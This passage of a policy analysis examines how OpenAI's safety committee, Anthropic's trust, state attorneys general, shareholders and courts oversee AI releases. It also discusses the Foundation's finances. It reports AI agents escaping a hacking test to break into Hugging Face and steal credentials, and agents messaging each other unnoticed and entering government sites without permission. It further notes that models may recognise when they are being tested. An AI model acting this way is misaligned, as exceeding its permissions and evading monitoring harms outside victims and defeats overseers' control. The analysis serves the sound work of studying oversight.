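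The trustees' right to advance notice of significant changes may not cover a new model. *The Filing*, a blog post on DEV Community, claims that the trustees also receive regular safety briefings, can ask for outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and can approve the reviewers. If so, the trustees have a useful way to check what management tells them, but a blog post is weak evidence for a legal right. None of these rights would let them refuse a release.

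This gap is odd because Anthropic said it designed the trust for "key junctures" whose consequences would reach far beyond the company. Releasing a dangerous model would clearly be one. Anthropic has warned investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at their expense. The warning makes a costly delay easier to defend, but it doesn't specify when the directors should order one.

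### What a part-time committee needs

An expert quoted in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) said California's deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the SSC. But its members are part-time directors, and several have demanding jobs elsewhere. To play that role, they need people to help them, reliable information, enough time and some idea of what would make them say no.

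OpenAI's Foundation has hired people to make grants and run its operations, but Not For Private Gain found no sign of dedicated oversight staff. Employees borrowed from the company would know OpenAI's systems well, but they would be checking the work of colleagues and managers they would later return to. The Foundation could afford its own experts. A team of 20 at $1 million each per year would cost $20 million, or 2% of the $1 billion the Foundation planned to spend within a year.

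Independent experts would help because test results are hard to interpret. OpenAI set traps for its models to see whether they would attack the systems around them when they could not solve a task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do this in 56% of the tests and that Astra never did. This is good news if Astra would behave the same way outside a test. But Anthropic has told investors that models may recognize when someone is testing them, which it called "a significant limitation" on its ability to assess safety (Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*). A committee member needs an expert who can find out whether Astra recognized that it was being tested.

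Kolter has a right to attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. He receives everything that managers regularly send the board and anything else they send it about safety. But the MOU does not promise him information that never reaches the board. If managers gave the board an inaccurate account, Kolter would receive the same one. Mira Murati testified that Altman once gave her an inaccurate account of a safety review. The committee would be better protected against inaccurate accounts if researchers could contact it directly and it could order its own tests.

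Even with good information, the committee has little time to review a model. Its members had less than four weeks between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the announcement of its upcoming release. In that time they would have had to understand the tests, question the researchers and judge whether new safeguards worked. A committee can ask for more time, as Kolter's has done, but each time it has to resist the pressure of an approaching launch.

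The last requirement is a standard for refusing a release. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking tasks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but about 85 in every 1,000 requests still got past the model's own refusals. Other safeguards may catch many of them. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is a matter of judgment, and members who haven't agreed on a limit beforehand may decide that whatever the latest model achieves is good enough.

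OpenAI had said it would update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level, because the framework did not set out safeguards for such models. But it rated Astra Critical without having made the update, and Not For Private Gain described OpenAI's safeguards as improvised. The safeguards may have been good, and OpenAI had promised in August to revise the framework, but it was setting the standard in the same weeks that it was deciding whether Astra met it.

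The committee also needs members willing to use its power. Tyler Whitmer, one of the lawyers behind Not For Private Gain, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the SSC has real power but may lack the "intestinal fortitude" to resist commercial pressure. Its four members at the time were Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. All but Kolter also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who serve on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

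Paul Christiano's arrival in September 2026 changed the balance of votes on the committee more than on the full board. If the committee decides by majority, Kolter previously had to persuade two of the three company directors to halt a release. If the other members have stayed, he and Christiano together now need to persuade only one.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test of their hacking skills. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, stole internal credentials, and copied several private collections of code. OpenAI took a week to realize its agents were responsible. By then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement.

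The agents belonged to models that OpenAI was testing internally, so a committee that looked only at finished models would have come too late. The important decisions were made by staff, and Not For Private Gain has pieced together several of them:

- In May, a team noticed that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance.
- On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to the hacking tests and advised that stopping them "was not required".
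- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed it and resumed the tests on 7 July.

Stopping the tests on 27 June would probably have cost OpenAI little compared with withdrawing a product from customers, so the incident is a poor example of profit being put ahead of safety. Staff may have been in a hurry to finish a valuable model, but they may also have misjudged the danger. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors consider only the mission, partly because of this incident. But a bad decision by employees does not show that directors considered shareholders' financial interests, though it suggests that the directors had not made caution routine among staff.

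It is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about the warning signs. Either the committee was told and did not prevent the attack, or it was not told and Kolter's right to information was of little use. After the attack, OpenAI said that the committee would oversee the company's investigation, which was an appropriate role for it.

The committee could have reduced the risk without following each test, by setting a standing rule that no hacking test may start unless the model's written reasoning is monitored. OpenAI had programs that check this reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it admitted that they did not run on the tests involved in the attack. The rule would have taken one decision, and part-time directors are better placed to make such a decision in advance than to notice trouble on a holiday weekend.

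### OpenAI's pauses and the model it held back

After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it improved the security of its systems. It also suspended work on Astra that did not meet its new security standards, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI To Slow Down Astra Model Release Over ‘Critical’ Cyber Capabilities*. One large training run for future versions of Astra stayed on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experiments were still on hold in September.

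Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities. The pauses delayed OpenAI's work on its next models, though the company has not said how much money they cost. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI explained what it had paused and why, but did not say whether the SSC had asked for any of the pauses.

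In late September, OpenAI again paused the training of its most advanced models, just after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without permission. OpenAI set no end date for this pause, saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*).

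On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was also holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of the model. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reported that the model had not stayed within the scope of its tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, which brought a risk of unauthorized behavior. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model, so good results for one version evidently do not guarantee the same for the next.

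CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* described the decision as OpenAI's own. The concerns came from its researchers, according to Beaumont, and an executive explained them to the public. OpenAI has not said whether the SSC agreed to the decision, insisted on it or simply received a report.

Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI less than holding back the first Astra would have, because customers could keep using the older version. But OpenAI still gave up the revenue from an upgrade and some of its competitive position. thezvi judged Anthropic's Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available that autumn, and expected it to stay ahead at least until OpenAI released a 6.2 version of Astra.

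### Anthropic's limits on Mythos and its own pause

Several months earlier, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that only about 40 organizations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, would be able to use its powerful model Mythos, and only to defend computer systems (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix weaknesses before attackers had similar tools. It gave up sales to everyone else, but gained goodwill among some of the world's largest companies shortly before listing its shares.

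The trust may have influenced this decision through the advisory role that CNA described, but that role did not give it the power to approve the decision. The trust's appointees did not become a majority of the board until a week later, so Anthropic's managers were not following the orders of a board that the trust had mostly chosen.

Anthropic's models also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments (simulated settings where models practice tasks) for several weeks. The pause delayed some research but did not take a product away from customers. It is not publicly known whether the trustees played any part in it.

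### Did the structures make the difference?

Supporters of nonprofit control could cite 2026 as a success. Both companies gave up some revenue or time for safety, and no group of investors replaced the companies' directors in response. Kolter's testimony is the strongest evidence for this view. He described formal delays that came before the summer's incidents put OpenAI under intense public scrutiny, and managers accepted them without resisting.

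But managers had other reasons to act in August and September. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement, officials were investigating, and Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown. OpenAI's announcement that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. An ordinary company might also have held the model back, just to avoid a second scandal.

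The earlier example of a delay shows how public pressure can do this. The delay cost $5 billion and prevented $20 billion of expected harm, so the owners would gain from it only if the company would bear more than a quarter of that harm. In a quiet year, they might expect it to bear 5%. After a widely reported attack, they might fear that another would bring lawsuits, lost customers and new laws, and expect the company to bear 30%. The delay would then save them $6 billion on average, more than it cost, and they would want it even if they cared nothing about the public.

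OpenAI's behavior before the restructuring also supports this explanation. When its models approached a higher level of biological risk in June 2025, it restricted access and sought more outside review, according to Asianet Newsable. The SSC already existed then but the new company rules did not, so this episode is stronger evidence against the importance of the restructuring than against the importance of the committee.

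The committee can also influence releases without publicly using its power. If managers expect the committee to reject an unsafe model, they may fix or shelve the model before asking for approval. GPT-6.1 Astra could be an example. But there would also be no public conflict if managers had never worried about the committee, so the absence of conflict is poor evidence for either explanation.

OpenAI and Anthropic hold records that could help settle the matter. Dates of meetings and requests would be more useful than general assurances that oversight is working.

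| Evidence | If the structures made the difference | If outside pressure was enough |
|---|---|---|
| Who first proposed a delay | The committee or trustees, against management's plan | Managers, before consulting either |
| When they proposed it | Before an incident became public | After publicity or contact with officials |
| How long the delay lasted | Longer than managers wanted | As long as managers had already planned |
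| What similar companies did | Those without nonprofit control released comparable models | They held back comparable models too |

Meta would be a useful comparison for the last row because no charity controls it and its models have also broken into other organizations' systems. The models compared would need to pose similar risks, since a company may release models more freely when they can do less harm.

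Based on the public record, outside pressure better explains what OpenAI did in August and September. The evidence that the SSC had an effect is stronger for the period before that, but it rests on one witness's brief description of two delays. Even if pressure was enough in 2026, OpenAI may one day have to decide on a dangerous model when no recent scandal has made caution good for business. The SSC would matter most then, because its members would have to ask for an expensive delay that neither customers nor officials were demanding.

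Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee has used its authority. OpenAI could publish the date and length of each delay, and whether management had wanted to go ahead, without revealing technical secrets. If one of Kolter's two formal requests delayed a valuable model for weeks before the public knew of any problem, that would be better evidence for nonprofit control than all the pauses that followed the attack on Hugging Face.

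## Who can enforce the mission from outside

OpenAI has not disclosed which models its safety committee delayed, and members of the public cannot force it to. They also could not sue if the committee stopped doing its job. Courts hear cases only from people with standing, which usually means a personal stake in the outcome or a statutory right to sue. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to benefit humanity, but that promise does not give members of the public standing. The outsiders who can sue over it are mainly public officials and some of the companies' shareholders.

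### State attorneys general

A charity has no owners to make sure its property is used for its purpose, so American law gives that job to state attorneys general. Two of them supervise OpenAI's charity. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where the charity is incorporated, represents its beneficiaries, whom the Delaware Department of Justice identifies as "all of humanity". Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, supervises the charitable assets it holds in his state.

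Other people can ask these officials to act. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Their petition, published by the San Francisco Foundation, cited court decisions that give the attorney general both the power and the duty to police such assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. The petitioners could not force Bonta to bring a case, and in practice attorneys general choose which cases to pursue.

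An attorney general's special authority covers the charity, so it reaches less of OpenAI's business now that the charity no longer manages the company directly. Not For Private Gain argues that the two attorneys general could still intervene if the Foundation kept company directors who undermined the mission, or if the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) approved a dangerous model for commercial reasons. A case about a model would be hard to win because courts rarely overrule directors who made an honest mistake after a careful review. The state would have a much better chance if the committee had approved the model without looking at the tests.

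### What California can demand

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) adds specific promises to these general duties. It entitles the state to different information depending on what OpenAI does.

| Event | What California receives |
|---|---|
| A change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material cut in the Class N rights, or a headquarters move out of the state | 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents, with all material facts |
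| A material change to the SSC's authority | Advance notice |
| The contract giving the SSC its approval right, and material amendments to it | A prompt copy |
| Ordinary business | Quarterly meetings with senior company managers and twice-yearly meetings with a committee of the Foundation's board |
| The release of a dangerous model | No specific notice |

If OpenAI's notice leaves out required information, it does not count as filed and the 21 days do not start. California can also hire experts to examine the proposed change and bill the Foundation, but only for transactions that require the 21-day notice. If Bonta wanted an expert to examine a model's safety tests, the MOU would not make the Foundation pay.

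If the Foundation agrees to a change that Bonta opposes, he has to go to the San Francisco Superior Court, which hears disputes under the MOU. The MOU sets no fines for breaking it, but a judge could presumably order OpenAI to do what it promised. Neither OpenAI nor Bonta can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

Bonta's promise not to object to the restructuring was also conditional on OpenAI having given him accurate information and left out nothing material. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI asked him to revisit the deal in light of evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit. Undoing the restructuring would be drastic, since investors have put more than $100 billion into the new company. If the evidence showed that OpenAI had withheld something important, Bonta would more likely use it to negotiate stronger conditions.

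The public is entitled to much less information than the state. OpenAI must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, but the MOU does not require the report to cover the SSC's decisions. In September 2026, shortly before the first report was due, Not For Private Gain listed eight topics it thought the report should cover, including what the SSC knew about the events leading to the Hugging Face attack.

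### California's lawsuit

Bonta announced a formal investigation of that attack in September 2026. At the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, and on 16 November he sued, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it had strict controls. It also says OpenAI recently admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that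 OpenAI's spokesperson replied that every major laboratory had identified the same problem and that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

The complaint also shows how little the state could learn from OpenAI. According to Bonta, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. By then, California had been entitled for a year to quarterly meetings with OpenAI's senior managers. Either the meetings did not cover these incidents or they did not give the state enough detail to understand them.

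Bonta claims that OpenAI broke California's law against unfair and deceptive business practices, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a community. Neither claim is based on charity law, so he could make both against a company that no charity controls. They are probably also easier to prove than a breach of the rule that OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission on safety issues. He would need evidence of what the directors considered to prove that breach, whereas a nuisance case can focus on what the agents did and the risk they created.

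California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to International Business Times' *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total, which would hardly affect OpenAI's decisions. If it instead counted 10 million misled customers, each defendant would owe $25 billion.

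Large penalties would be awkward for an official who is supposed to protect charitable assets. A penalty on the Foundation would take money from its mission, and a penalty on the company would reduce the value of the Foundation's shares. A court order to monitor tests properly would avoid much of this problem and do more for safety. By mid-November, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

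Other states have used laws that apply to any company. At least eight were already suing OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's Office filed a complaint in June 2026 under consumer-protection law and common law, and sought to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Florida later asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI's work on its most advanced models unless a third party oversaw it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Such an order would restrict OpenAI more than anything in the MOU.

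California can also enforce some of a laboratory's own safety promises. Under SB 53, a state law on the most capable AI models, a developer can owe up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its published safety framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published a new framework to comply with the law, separate from its Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain considers the new framework weaker because it mostly covers models released outside the company and omits the promise to stop further development at a critical level of danger. That promise remains in the Preparedness Framework, which the state may not be able to enforce under SB 53.

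### The tax authority

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can revoke a charity's tax exemption, and it can tax insiders who receive more from a charity than they give in return. An insider who received $10 million too much would owe a tax of $2.5 million, and another $20 million if they failed to repay the excess in time. This could deter a director from steering an overpriced contract to a company they own.

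Experts and advocates told CalMatters that details of the restructuring could revive worries that OpenAI was misusing charitable tax exemptions. The IRS is not publicly known to have acted on those worries, although it keeps its audits confidential. The IRS is also poorly suited to protecting safety, because revoking the Foundation's exemption would leave the charity with less money for its mission and would not stop the company from releasing the same models.

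### Shareholders of a public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation (PBC) has no official specifically responsible for enforcing its public benefit. Delaware law leaves this to shareholders, who can sue over how directors weigh profit against the public's interests. To sue, shareholders must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

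| | OpenAI Group | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Listed on an exchange | No | Yes |
| Approximate value in November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | $1.5 trillion at the offer price |
| Value of 2% of the shares | $25 billion | $30 billion |
| Smallest holding that can sue | $25 billion | $2 million |

Anthropic's listing therefore gave thousands of investors the right to sue over how its directors balance these interests. About 20,600 shares would have been enough to sue at the first day's closing price. An advocacy group could buy that many and argue that the directors had neglected the public, but a hedge fund could do the same and argue that a safety delay had neglected shareholders. Funds have more money for lawsuits and more to gain from winning them, so the lower threshold may help investors who want faster releases more than it helps the public.

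Either lawsuit would probably fail unless the directors had a conflict of interest or had barely considered the question, because Delaware law leaves the balance largely to them. Owning company stock does not by itself count as a conflict over how to balance these interests. Directors without a conflict also rarely have to pay damages personally for balancing badly, because the law does not treat this as bad faith or disloyalty unless the company's certificate says so.

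At OpenAI, the Foundation easily owns enough shares to bring a case, but nine of its 11 directors would be suing a board they also sit on. Microsoft owns enough too, though it has little reason to sue OpenAI for focusing too much on profit.

Shareholders also lack information they would need to enforce the mission. Delaware requires a PBC to report to them on its public benefit only every two years, and the report doesn't have to be public or checked by anyone outside the company. OpenAI's annual public report is an improvement, but it comes from the MOU rather than Delaware law.

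### Giving up the status

A company can stop being a PBC by amending its certificate of incorporation. Until 2020, Delaware normally required two-thirds of shareholders to approve this. Now the board proposes the change, and a majority of the voting stock is enough unless the certificate requires more.

OpenAI would also need the Foundation's written approval, and California would get its 21 days' notice, because the change would affect the article that states the company's mission. At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1% of the votes could be enough to win the shareholder vote, but the board would have to propose the change first. To propose it, the three directors elected with the founders' votes would need the support of at least one of the four directors from the trust's side.

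Musk's company xAI had no charity or trust that could stop it from giving up its benefit status. It was founded in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, that state's version of the same form. CNBC reported in August 2025, citing state records, that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. The change didn't become widely known for more than a year, so investors and customers who valued the public commitment had little chance to object. xAI may not have behaved any differently afterwards, since the status had required so little of it.

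### Who can enforce Anthropic's trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has no beneficiaries who could sue its trustees for neglecting their work. Delaware law generally lets a purpose trust's agreement name someone to enforce it, or lets a court appoint someone. Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who helped design the LTBT, wrote in 2023 that its agreement gave the right to enforce it to Anthropic and to groups of shareholders who had held a large enough stake in the company for long enough.

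These are odd choices for enforcing a trust that is meant to restrain the company and its investors. Reckless managers would hardly want Anthropic to sue the trustees for failing to challenge them. Large shareholders such as Google and Amazon would be more likely to sue the trustees for doing too much than for doing too little. The arrangement makes more sense as protection against trustees who abuse their power, a reasonable worry when Anthropic was giving a new and untested body the right to elect its directors.

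An attorney general could enforce the mission if the law treated the trust as a charity. But the trustees' purpose includes shareholders' financial interests, which a charity cannot promote for their own sake. The trust also holds a special share with almost no economic value, so it has few assets that could be misused. Jennings might argue that a trust for the benefit of humanity is charitable anyway. Unless a court agreed, she would probably lack the authority she has over OpenAI's Foundation.

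Anthropic also has no agreement like OpenAI's MOU, so it does not have to notify a state before it weakens the trust. California could still sue Anthropic over a dangerous test under the laws it used against OpenAI, but it probably could not sue on the grounds that the trustees had stopped caring about the mission.

### What Musk's lawsuit decided

Musk was a rival of OpenAI when he sued in 2024, but he had also co-founded it and donated $38 million. He accused Altman, Greg Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of "stealing a charity" by building a for-profit business on it. Tabios valued Musk's claim at $150 billion.

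Musk also asked the state to join his lawsuit. Bonta's office declined in 2025 because Musk had not shown that joining would serve the public interest, according to PYMNTS. The office was also concerned that he might be trying to use OpenAI's charitable resources for his own ends, and pointed to an unsolicited $97 billion bid for OpenAI by a group he led. The law usually leaves charity cases to officials partly because a private person with standing may care about the charity but may also want to damage a competitor or buy its assets cheaply.

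The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused in March 2025 to block the restructuring while the case continued. Law360 lists a motion to dismiss from California's attorney general and a brief from Jennings among the filings. The trial began in Oakland in spring 2026 and lasted three weeks. OpenAI's lawyers argued that nobody had made a binding agreement to keep it purely a nonprofit, and that it had needed commercial funding to develop advanced AI.

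On 18 May, the jury deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the case. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reported that the cut-off dates for his three claims were August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, and that the jurors found any harm to him came before those dates. OpenAI had announced its for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, which gave him years to object.

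The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments (International Business Times, *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*, 2026). The verdict is therefore not proof that OpenAI kept to its mission, or that Musk would have won if he had filed earlier. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The appeal xAI pursued there in the summer is a separate case about trade secrets.

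The verdict also leaves the attorneys general free to bring their own cases. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a charitable trust, much longer than Musk had. Bonta's promise not to object to the 2025 restructuring would complicate a case about that deal, but not one about how the Foundation has behaved since.

Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's oversight came from Musk's lawsuit, even though he lost. Kolter described the SSC's delays under oath, and Mira Murati testified about the safety review that Altman had allegedly misdescribed. Neither the MOU nor Delaware's PBC law had required OpenAI to publish any of this.

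### What securities law can bring out

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that discloses what a reasonable investor would consider important, including the main risks. The SEC can delay the sale until the company fills gaps in the document. If the prospectus misleads investors, they can sue for their losses.

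EyesOnOpenAI's request that the SEC pause OpenAI's listing relies on this power. If the agency agreed, OpenAI might have to say how it defines a safety and security issue, and whether the SSC can block a release that investors are counting on. It might also have to file the contract that gives the committee its approval right, because companies usually have to file contracts that are important to their business.

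Anthropic's prospectus revealed that the trust fills only three of seven board seats by itself, after critics had spent years asking the company for details of the trust's power. A filing can also expose another company's affairs. The OpenAI executives' stakes in Cerebras came out when the chip company filed to go public, according to ArcaMax.

Investors who bought shares after reading that the mission might reduce profits would have a weak complaint if it did. But the SEC's job is to protect investors, and it cannot reject a company because its models are dangerous or its charity is passive. OpenAI could satisfy the disclosure rules by stating in its prospectus that nine directors sit on both boards, and would not have to change the boards. Because Altman has postponed the listing, OpenAI can keep its draft prospectus confidential for now.

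### How far public enforcers can be relied on

Attorneys general can demand documents, act without a financial stake in the company, and win orders that a court can enforce. No other outsider can do all three. They have changed OpenAI's structure more than any critic or shareholder. Without their review, the charity would probably have given up control under the December 2024 plan.

The attorneys general, Bonta and Jennings, had the most influence before the restructuring closed, because OpenAI needed their agreement and its investors had set a deadline. When they wrote to OpenAI's board in 2025 about chatbots and children's safety, they noted that the restructuring was "subject to review", according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*. Since October 2025 they have no longer been able to withhold agreement and have had to persuade a judge, unless OpenAI proposes another change that they can challenge.

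Going to court takes time. Bonta sued four months after the Hugging Face attack, which is quick for a complex case. But in that time, OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability as critically dangerous, released it, and decided to hold back its successor. A ruling could take years. State officials can punish a bad decision or change the rules for later ones, but they are unlikely to stop a particular release in time.

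State attorneys general have few AI specialists. In February 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta was still building his office's expertise through a new AI program, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian-language report on a Reuters interview. The same office pursues scams and polluters and oversees thousands of other charities, while OpenAI can assign whole teams to a single model.

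Politics could make enforcement weaker or more aggressive. The Los Angeles Times reported that California's budget has moved from deficit to surplus partly because of AI investment, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta listed OpenAI's commitment to stay in the state alongside its promises on safety. A company that provides so much money and so many jobs may expect gentle treatment, but Bonta's lawsuit is good evidence that it cannot count on this.

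Companies also try to get the officials to act against their rivals. A few weeks before the Musk trial, OpenAI asked both attorneys general to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). Voters can also replace an attorney general with one who has different priorities. President Trump has signed an order aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Laws on charities and public nuisance are much older than AI and may be harder to block.

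State officials are probably better at protecting the Foundation's formal powers than at making it use them. OpenAI has to give California 21 days' notice before the Foundation gives up its right to choose the board, so Bonta would have a specific change to challenge and time to prepare. If the SSC stopped asking hard questions, he would get no notice. He could reduce that risk by asking at each quarterly meeting which models the committee had reviewed, what it had asked for and how long any delay had lasted.

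## What follows when the charity's wealth is shares in the company it controls

The OpenAI Foundation is supposed to put safety ahead of the company's profits, but it also owns a large part of the company. At the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion of shares in OpenAI Group and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year. If a safety decision lowered the value of its shares by 10%, the Foundation would lose $14 billion, about 340 times its 2025 grants.

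These figures come from a tax filing that the New York Times obtained. They make the Foundation the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation, according to IT Home's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the filing. But most of this wealth is in OpenAI shares, which are not publicly traded, so to pay for large grants the Foundation has to find a private buyer for some of them, borrow, or get money from the company.

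### What the Foundation gives away

OpenAI's charity spent $51 million in 2018, when it still ran the laboratory itself, and $3.3 million in 2019, after it set up the for-profit subsidiary. The charity's grants came to $7.6 million in 2024, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*. Nearly all of the 2025 grants came from one program, which gave $40.5 million to 208 community nonprofits.

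When the restructuring closed in October 2025, the Foundation promised $25 billion, with no deadline, for health and for what Taylor called AI resilience, meaning technical work that helps society benefit from AI and withstand its risks. In March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion within a year, and by early December it had approved grants worth that much and paid out several hundred million dollars. At $1 billion a year, spending the full $25 billion would take 25 years.

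The 2026 grants include more than $125 million for scientific datasets. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) argued that some valuable datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough reason to pay for them. Funding such datasets is a good use of charitable money. Another $50 million went to 163 nonprofits that provide community services, arts and local journalism, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

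Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, called the OpenAI Foundation's first grants "an embarrassingly small amount of money" in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). That criticism is somewhat weaker now, though $1 billion is still only 0.6% of the OpenAI Foundation's assets. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that whether OpenAI's product serves humanity is equally important. The OpenAI Foundation would be doing its job badly if it gave away billions but let the company release a dangerous model.

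Grants can also make critics more reluctant to speak. PICO California, a network of community groups that belongs to the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, received $450,000 from the Foundation. It said the grant came with no unusual limits on its advocacy, and it planned to stay in the coalition. One grant of that size is weak evidence either way. The pressure to stay quiet will be stronger once some nonprofits rely on the Foundation for much of their budget.

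### How the warrant pays out

The Foundation also holds a warrant, a contract that lets it acquire more shares at a set price in the future. OpenAI says the warrant pays out if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, in 2040. The further the share price is above the set price at that point, the more shares the Foundation receives.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a share costs $10 today, the set price is $100 and the warrant covers 1 million shares. If a share is worth $90 in 2040, the Foundation gets nothing from the warrant. At $110 it gains $10 on each share, or $10 million in total, which it could take as about 91,000 shares. At $150, a share price 36% higher, it gains $50 million, which is five times as much.

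The long wait should encourage patience, because a three-month delay in 2027 would reduce the warrant's payout only if it still affected the share price in 2040. But a warrant also encourages risk-taking, because its holder gains from very good outcomes and loses nothing extra from very bad ones. The next table compares a cautious plan with a risky one for a charity that owns 1 million shares as well as the warrant.

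| | Cautious plan | Risky plan |
|---|---|---|
| Share price in 2040 | $90 | $20 or $150, equally likely |
| Average value of the shares | $90 million | $85 million |
| Average value of the warrant | Nothing | $25 million |
| Average total | $90 million | $110 million |

The risky plan is worse for ordinary shareholders on average, but better for this charity. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion when the restructuring closed, so a tenfold rise would make it worth at least $5 trillion. The warrant matters most if OpenAI becomes extraordinarily powerful, which is also when a reckless decision could do the most harm. The charity's old claim on everything above the investors' profit cap had the same weakness. The charity's directors, however, have a duty to the mission that an ordinary warrant holder doesn't have.

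### Why a charity could accept the loss

A charity has no owners, so the OpenAI Foundation has no investors whose savings shrink when its shares in OpenAI fall. The loss falls instead on patients, workers and others whom a later grant might have helped. They would probably never know about it, and they can't vote out the directors.

The Foundation can also absorb a large loss without cutting its grants, because the grants are small relative to the value of its shares. A 10% fall would have erased $14 billion, or 14 times its yearly grants of $1 billion, but the remaining $126 billion would still have been enough for 126 years of grants at that rate. To pay the whole $25 billion pledge at once, the Foundation would have had to sell about 18% of its shares before the fall, 20% after it, or 36% if the shares had lost half their value.

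The charity's wealth could still influence a safety decision through its mission. OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety issues, but the mission is to benefit humanity, and grants for medical research also do that. A director could argue that a delay harms the mission because it leaves less money for grants.

In the earlier example, a delay cost the company $5 billion and prevented $20 billion of expected harm. With a stake of about 22%, the Foundation would bear $1.1 billion of the cost. If directors counted only that loss, they would have reason to delay unless each dollar of grants did more than $18 of good. Few directors could defend that figure. But if the delay prevented only $6 billion of harm, grants would need to do only about $5.50 of good per dollar to justify the release, and an optimistic director could easily believe that research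 into Alzheimer's disease does that much.

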